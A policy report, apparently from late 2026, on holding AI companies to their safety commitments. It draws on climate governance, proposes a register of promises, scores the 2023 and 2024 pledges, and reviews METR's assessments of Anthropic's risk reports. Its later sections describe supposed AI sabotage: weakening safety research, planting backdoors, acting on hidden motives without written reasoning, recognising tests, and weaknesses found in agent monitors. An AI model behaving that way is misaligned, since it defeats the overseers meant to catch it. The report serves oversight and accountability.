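The Greenhouse Gas Protocol faced a more serious dispute in 2026. The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental nonprofit, runs the Protocol jointly with a business association. The Kleinman Center's *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol* criticizes the lack of scientists on the Protocol's steering committee and of environmental groups on its standards board. Danny Cullenward resigned from the standards board in June. He and another member, the forest ecologist Heather Keith, had filed a complaint alleging that the Protocol broke its own governance rules. Aronoff's *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?* (2026) describes accusations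 of industry capture and secret working groups. According to REDD-Monitor (2026), a Protocol spokesperson said an independent review had found "some process shortcomings" but "no material breach".

In September more than 40 organizations, including Oxfam and Transparency International, published an open letter, *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*. They ask standards bodies to disclose their funders and the amounts given, publish members' interests, and explain what they did with consultation comments. They also say that industry should have no part in choosing non-industry representatives. They want assessors to be independent of the companies they assess and to face limits on selling them other services.

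WRI (2026) welcomed the principles in October. The letter asks the Protocol to commit to them and report publicly on how it applies them, which would be harder than welcoming them.

In *Governing Climate Credibility* (Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, 2026), McGivern, Becker and colleagues had already reviewed five standards bodies, including the SBTi and the Protocol. They found that all five had systems for managing conflicts of interest, but outsiders often couldn't trace how evidence and comments had led to a decision. Formal ways to evaluate the bodies' boards were mostly missing. They report that all five bodies responded positively. The bodies had also given the researchers extensive input, which probably made the review better informed but may have softened it.

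### A public register of AI companies' promises

A public register could make it harder for AI companies to let promises disappear. It would keep each promise in its original wording and record when it was due, how the company changed it and what happened. An entry for an imaginary company might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original promise | "We will publish a safety report before releasing any new frontier model" |
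| Evidence | Dated copy of the company's web page |
| Unclear terms | The company has not defined "frontier" |
| Due | Before each release |
| Later changes | 3 May 2027: "before" became "within 30 days of"; no reason given |
| Outcome for the June model | Released 10 June, report published 2 July: missed the original promise, kept the revised one |

AI companies often revise their safety frameworks, so the register should record both outcomes. It should also include the company's reasons for each change, since a revision can strengthen a promise or correct a mistake.

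If a company reported nothing within about 60 days of the due date, the entry would change to "no outcome reported". The editors should display that label as prominently as "missed". Otherwise an AI company would have the same reason to stay silent as the companies with expired climate targets. If a promise is too vague to check, the editors should mark it as uncheckable on the day they add it, or companies could protect their records by making vaguer promises.

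Due dates would be harder to track for AI safety commitments than for climate targets. A climate target for 2020 has a known deadline, but a promise to add safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold may fall due without anyone outside the company knowing. The editors could ask the company at every release which of its conditional promises now apply. A false answer would at least be on record if the truth came out later.

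### Who could run it, and what it would miss

A university or nonprofit could start the register without the companies' permission, because their frameworks are public. The Net Zero Tracker, whose partners include Oxford University and the NewClimate Institute, already does similar work on climate pledges, and METR's index of frameworks would be a useful starting point. The companies could reply to entries but not edit them. They shouldn't fund the register, because that would create a conflict of interest, as would funding from donors with large stakes in AI companies.

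A government could go further by requiring companies to report outcomes. But it might be reluctant to embarrass a company whose models it uses, and a later government could close the register. A safer arrangement would be for the government to collect the reports and let independent groups copy and publish them. Whoever runs the register should avoid data agreements like CDP's, because the public needs to know which company broke which promise.

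The register would still omit promises that companies make privately and much of what happens with models they use only in-house. Its editors could confirm that a company published a test result on time, but not that the test was good. They should not rank companies by the percentage of promises kept, because a company that made only three easy promises could score 100%.

The register would also need readers. Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce the results of climate targets on fixed dates, as they do with earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look. The register's editors could similarly publish a monthly list of promises about to fall due. There is some evidence that press attention helps. Gosier describes a study on Fordham University's news site in which companies were less likely to change their climate targets deceptively if the media had covered controversies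 about their emissions.

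## AI company pledges of 2023 and 2024 and attempts to score them

Any register of AI companies' promises would have to start with two sets that companies made to governments, one at the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither set came with a process for checking whether the companies kept them. Researchers have since scored companies on what they publish, and the OECD has sent companies a common questionnaire. Meanwhile, several companies have rewritten their safety frameworks.

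### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House accord of 2026 is a separate agreement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the wording of the 2023 commitments. The table shortens that wording and adds what an outsider could check.

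| Companies promised to | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | Published accounts of the tests |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Whether a company belongs to a forum, but not what it tells the other members |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Almost nothing without access to the company's systems |
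| Reward people who report weaknesses | Whether a reward program exists and covers AI |
| Develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images | The product's output |
| Report models' abilities, limits and suitable uses | Whether the reports exist, but not always whether they are accurate |
| Research risks to society and empower safety teams | Published research, but not how much authority the teams have |
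| Help solve society's greatest challenges | Announced projects, with no standard for how much is enough |

The promises had no deadlines. Companies said they would start immediately and continue until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4. If "current" meant the frontier on the day of each release, the commitments would never have applied to a company that stayed just behind the leaders. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

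### A deadline set in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, including most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text of the commitments.

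The companies also agreed that the frameworks would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how the companies chose them, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Twelve of the twenty eventual signatories were on METR's list of companies that had done so in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

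The promises about openness are harder to assess. Companies agreed to publish how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company decides for itself when those exceptions apply. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks, so a company that involves no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so.

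### How researchers scored sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. For example, they split the promise about rewards into whether the company offers rewards for finding weaknesses in its AI and whether its existing program for software bugs covers AI systems. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

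A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read companies' blogs, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company on its flagship model. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

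The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
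|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 (Anthropic) | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 (Google) | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Third-party reporting of weaknesses | 34% | 3 (Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI) | 8 |
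| Security of model weights | 23% | 1 (Palantir) | 10 |

The paper's detailed tables give Palantir full marks for protecting model weights, but its text lists the company among those that scored zero. This is why the paper gives the average score for weight security as both 23% and 17%.

The 92% for marking AI-made content is also misleading, because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks automatically. Companies earned 256 of the 480 possible points overall, including 59 of the 64 for this commitment. Without it, the average falls to 47%:

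(256 − 59) ÷ (480 − 64) ≈ 0.47

The 64% score for public reporting combines easy and difficult disclosures, and companies did much better on the easy ones. All 16 described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for publishing safety evaluations.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The forum publishes guidance on safety frameworks, which may have helped them score higher. But its members are among the largest AI developers, with more staff to write reports, so the gap doesn't show that membership improved their behavior.

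### Not done or not published?

A zero in the study can mean that a company didn't do something, or that it did but published no evidence. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. Even if every published claim is true, the real rate at which companies met the indicators could be anywhere from 53% to 100%.

Whether a low score more likely reflects inaction or nondisclosure depends on the commitment. A reward program works only if people know about it, so if researchers can't find one, it probably doesn't exist. But a company might have a good reason to keep secret how it detects disloyal employees, because the details could help a thief. The low score for weight security is therefore much weaker evidence of neglect than the low score for third-party reporting.

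The researchers gave credit for any adequate positive step and did not subtract points for contradictory behavior, so a point doesn't prove much either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies' own summaries can be too vague to score. Salesforce said its bug bounty program fulfilled the commitment on third-party reporting, but it didn't say whether the program covered AI, so the researchers gave it no point. They preferred Anthropic's web page that lists each commitment beside the company's actions, and they recommended that companies publish a report within about six months of making a commitment.

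That report could adapt the codes that climate inventories use to mark gaps. A company would mark each promise as "done, evidence published", "done, evidence withheld", "not done" or "does not apply". Evaluators could then inspect the withheld evidence in confidence, and companies without image models would no longer get full marks for watermarking images.

The study describes companies as they were almost two years ago. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is more recent, but it grades nine developers' safety practices and doesn't measure whether they kept these eight promises.

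### The OECD's 39 questions

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers as part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire for companies to report how they apply the code. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, surveyed the AI community and interviewed people who had designed or used the questionnaire.

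The 39 questions cover seven subjects:

- how the organization identifies risks
- how it manages them and protects its systems
- what it publishes about its AI
- who is responsible for decisions and incidents
- how it labels AI-made content
- what safety research it supports
- how its work benefits society

Nine of the 24 organizations were from Japan and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, but three had fewer than ten. The 24 included telecommunications companies and consultancies as well as model developers.

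Bogen and colleagues found the answers difficult to compare. Reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some gave links instead of answers, which makes it hard to track changes over time if the linked pages are edited.

Many questions asked whether an organization did something but did not ask for details. Organizations described red-teaming and safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most also did not distinguish their current practices from their plans.

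The common tables in climate reports avoid most of these problems, because every government fills in the same rows and an expert team reviews the tables. A company responding to the OECD decides for itself whether an answer covers one model or the whole company, and no expert team checks the answer.

However, emissions are easier to put in a table than a company's decision-making process. The questionnaire is more like the part of a Paris transparency report in which governments describe their climate policies. Those descriptions vary too, but reviewers can ask a government why it left something out.

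The loose format did let very small firms take part, and completing the questionnaire can help an organization find gaps and decide who is responsible for what. Stricter questions might deter companies from taking part. Participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

Bogen and colleagues recommend a mix of open and structured questions, some numerical measures, and clear labels for planned work. They also want organizations to state which parts of a report were independently audited, when, and what the audits found. This wouldn't require an audit, but it would let readers know which parts had not been audited.

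### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times since September 2023. An early revision shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change corrects the policy or weakens it. The original policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months, relaxing a rule it had just broken. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That reason is plausible, and outsiders would probably never have discovered the delay if the company had not disclosed it.

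The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

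Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits the company to a delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Outsiders would struggle to check either condition, because both depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unreleased models.

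Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

- **Unclear thresholds:** its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily show that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had come out.
- **Slow governments:** the company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but this mostly didn't happen.
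- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach:** a RAND report found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

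This argument is weak because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it signed the White House commitments alongside them. A promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing. If the company can drop the promise as that moment approaches, others have little reason to rely on it.

People disagree about whether such policies ever promised a pause regardless of what competitors did. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, one person quoted an earlier description of these commitments, which said that developers would delay a model "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same description also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the industry. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, the person who led the policy's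 rewrite defends nearly all of it but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

The new policy also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, whose promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for competition. However, the commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. Whether Anthropic broke its commitment depends on how much change that clause permits.

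### Fewer promises, more reports

Anthropic promised less but became easier to check in some ways. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must have an outside expert review the report if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. About once a year, it will pay an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like reviewers under the Paris Agreement, that party will not judge whether the results were good enough.

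Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the original wording, target date and outcome of past goals, much like a register of promises. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026.

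This is a useful outcome goal, though Anthropic judged the result itself. Another goal was to "launch" ambitious security research projects. The company did so by April and replaced the goal with more detailed ones, which was sensible, because starting a project doesn't make a model's weights safer.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why a reviewer needs to know which version applied. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each grow threefold in a year, their combined effect is a ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be:

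9 × 9 = 81 times

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold referred to the progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Both changes may be reasonable, but the July change ruled out one argument that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

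On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a report dated the previous day, Anthropic said that its newest model probably hadn't met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but an outsider can't easily check a threshold that depends on a company's expectations.

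Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a company may pause even after weakening its promise to do so, but Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes without breaking a promise.

### OpenAI's revision

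OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original rated dangers as low, medium, high or critical, while the new version has only the "High" and "Critical" thresholds. The company also stopped treating persuasion as one of the main dangers it tracks and said it would handle the problem through other policies. It presented the new version as clearer and more focused on severe risks.

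OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check first that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company's list of changes left out its weaker promise to test fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular task). Companies can prevent this kind of dispute by publishing a marked-up comparison of the old and new versions, as Anthropic does for most of its revisions.

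Not all revisions weaken a framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

### No rule that promises must get stronger

Under the Paris Agreement, each new national pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the previous one. A government may also adjust its current pledge at any time to make it more ambitious. Nobody can punish a government that weakens its pledge, but critics can cite the rule against it.

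Brazil tested that standard in 2020. Its government kept its target of cutting emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. The same percentage then allowed about 400 million tonnes more in 2030:

- **Before:** 2.1 × 0.57 ≈ 1.2 billion tonnes
- **After:** 2.8 × 0.57 ≈ 1.6 billion tonnes

Campaigners accused the government of weakening its pledge, and a new government restored the earlier limit in 2023.

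The Seoul commitments say only that companies' approaches "may evolve". A rule like the Paris Agreement's would be harder to apply to safety frameworks, because they usually contain no number to compare. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause and added regular risk reports. People who care most about preventing a dangerous release will judge that exchange differently from people who care most about openness.

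A strict ban on weakening promises could also lead companies to promise less at the start, and it would force them to keep rules that turned out badly, such as a test schedule that leads to rushed work.

A better rule would let companies weaken a promise, but only slowly and publicly. The rule could require a company to list every clause it had weakened, give its reasons, wait 90 days before the change took effect, and finish assessing any model already in testing under the old terms. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn that a promise has been weakened until the change is in force.

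## Independent reviews of AI developers' safety claims

In October 2025 METR, the nonprofit that keeps the index of safety frameworks, published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers saw confidential evidence and commented on the company's facts, reasoning and conclusion, not just on whether it had followed its own procedures. Of the AI reviews published by then, this review was the closest to climate expert review.

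### The 2025 sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues asked whether the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might, without anyone telling them to, do something that contributed to a catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model weakening safety research, hiding back doors in code or corrupting the training data of later models. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, for three main reasons:

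1. Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks.
2. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing such tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one conversation to the next.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft review by its own staff, sample data from its tests, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about a capability threshold. The reviewers also asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. They followed up in writing and in calls with staff.

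Anthropic redacted small parts of the public report, mostly about how it trains its models and how they differ from one another. The reviewers read the redacted text, thought the redactions were justified, and confirmed that the public version marks every redaction. But they could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

The reviewers had to take some of the company's answers on trust, so a company determined to mislead them could probably have done so. They couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models. They also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time they published. That employee's account was consistent with the company's.

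The review doesn't mention a fee. METR raises money from donors, and its *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. According to its home page, AI companies have also given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they charge for use. METR depends on these companies much less than a carbon auditor depends on clients' fees, but it couldn't do this kind of work if they stopped giving it access.

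### A wrong answer about training

METR graded 16 of Anthropic's claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. Its main objection was to the second reason, Anthropic's argument that a model with a harmful motive would need to think through its plan in writing, where staff or monitoring software would probably notice. The reviewers thought a model might act on such a motive "instinctively", without writing anything down. This was more likely if training had penalized suspicious reasoning, because the model could then have learned to leave out the reasoning and keep the behavior. For the same reason, the model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

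The reviewers therefore needed to know how Anthropic had trained the model's written reasoning. The company first answered that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but it would have gone uncorrected if METR had only sent a questionnaire, as the OECD does.

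Anthropic made other changes too. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of which are new. At METR's request, the public report also describes some of the redacted evidence about differences between models.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so the review provides little evidence that the risk from Opus 4's successors is low.

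The review took ten weeks, compared with about seven and a half months for a Paris review. But it began on 20 August 2025, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4, so it couldn't affect the decision to release the model.

### Reviews in 2026

METR published several more reviews over the following year. According to METR (2026), Anthropic showed the reviewers five passages missing from the public version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and answered more than two dozen questions. METR published the reviewers' assessments of both the 11 February version and the revised version of 3 March, so readers can see what the reviewers objected to before Anthropic fixed it. For the 2025 report, readers can see only the number of objections.

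In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated AI research. METR again published both an original review and an updated one based on changes it expected Anthropic to make.

The same month, METR reported on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

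METR's staff have tested safeguards directly as well as reviewing documents. One employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

Many outside testers get far less time and access. Some told reporters that companies now gave them days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testers often share a single capped connection to the model, so they reach the cap before they can finish a large test.

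### A proposal for full audits

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more demanding system in which auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only employees use, the computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous if thieves can copy it or executives ignore the results.

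Auditors would cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing AI, for example for cyberattacks
- AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended
- theft of models or user data
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI

For each kind, they would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice would let them criticize a company that faithfully follows a weak safety framework, whereas reviewers under the Paris Agreement can't criticize a government for making a weak pledge.

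The researchers define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also look at risks across the company.
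- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

Auditors would get more access at each level. Depending on the audit, they could examine the model's internals, training records, how the company allocates its computing power and minutes of decisions, and they could interview staff. An audit would expire when its assumptions stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model.

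Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR, and those organizations would gain work if audits became standard. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to want the nonprofit supervisor the paper recommends, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

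### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that it did not train its model's written reasoning to look harmless, which is close to a claim Anthropic had to correct in 2025. The table shows how auditors might check the company's claim at each level. The examples and percentages are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Level | What auditors might do | Chance of missing a false claim | Chance the claim is false after a pass |
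|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Question the company, read its summary of the training and test the model | 70% | 15% |
| AAL-2 | Inspect training records and interview engineers privately | 30% | 7% |
| AAL-3 | Choose their own samples of training data and compare the records with computing use | 10% | 2% |
| AAL-4 | Use tamper-proof records to confirm that these training runs, and no others, produced the model | 1% | 0.2% |

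The last column assumes that one in five such claims is false to begin with and that true claims always pass. For AAL-2, the calculation is:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

With these numbers, an AAL-1 audit lowers the chance of a false claim only from 20% to 15%. AAL-2 brings the biggest improvement, because engineers and training records can reveal honest mistakes that the people answering the questionnaire didn't know about. The higher levels mostly protect against deliberate deception. If a company faked its records, AAL-2 auditors might read them carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

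### How auditors would handle trade secrets

Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep some information private. They suggest that a few members of the audit team could read especially sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyze material too sensitive to share even with them and give the auditors a summary. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version.

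The AI summaries would need checking too, since an auditor who can't see the original material can't easily tell what a summary has left out. Having auditors read the original material on the developer's premises seems safer for important evidence.

Companies' worries about leaks are reasonable. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and had later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, which is another reason to leave the documents with the developers.

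### Putting evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks and said Anthropic would adopt the idea regardless of what other companies did. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for evaluators inside AI companies.

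More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. **Independence:** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Variety:** each company should admit several organizations with different expertise and let them disclose disagreements.
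3. **Openness:** evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only through a time-limited process.
4. **Protection:** companies must not punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, and the evaluators' funding should be safe if they report some.
5. **Access:** evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

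Anthropic started giving METR this kind of access in October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

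Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, pointed out that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

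The arrangement largely meets the forum's conditions on variety and access. However, the multi-year business partnership that Accenture and Anthropic announced in December 2025 is hard to reconcile with the first condition, independence.

METR's independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written before the six employees moved in, the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

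The last objection is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access after a damaging report, whereas a bank can't shut out its supervisors. Still, the ties haven't stopped METR from criticizing the company. Its May review found a major conclusion inadequately supported, and in November it disagreed with Anthropic about whether some models had crossed a danger threshold.

### The November assessment and its redactions

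The November disagreement was about how close AI had come to doubling Anthropic's rate of progress, one way of crossing the company's threshold for automated AI research. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. The company said the true figure could plausibly be higher, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

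The public wording was accurate, but readers could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers learned of the difference only because an outsider had seen both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, though the review may not have prompted the announcement.

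METR also published its own assessment of the speed-up, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty.

Outsiders can't check how METR reached these results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

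Even before this assessment came out, Evelyn Aswad questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The law and policy site Just Security published Aswad's article, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, on 22 October 2026. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Aswad, but a British parliamentary committee soon got an answer about the redactions.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask what the redactions were based on. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off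 the company was still assessing.

Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish the evidence, because publication could make the problem worse if the evidence explains how to speed up AI research. But that reason is much less convincing for withholding it from a parliamentary committee that could have read it in confidence.

### How these reviews compare with climate review

The table compares Paris reviews with METR's first review and its newer arrangement inside Anthropic.

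| Question | Paris expert review | METR's 2025 review | METR inside Anthropic since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
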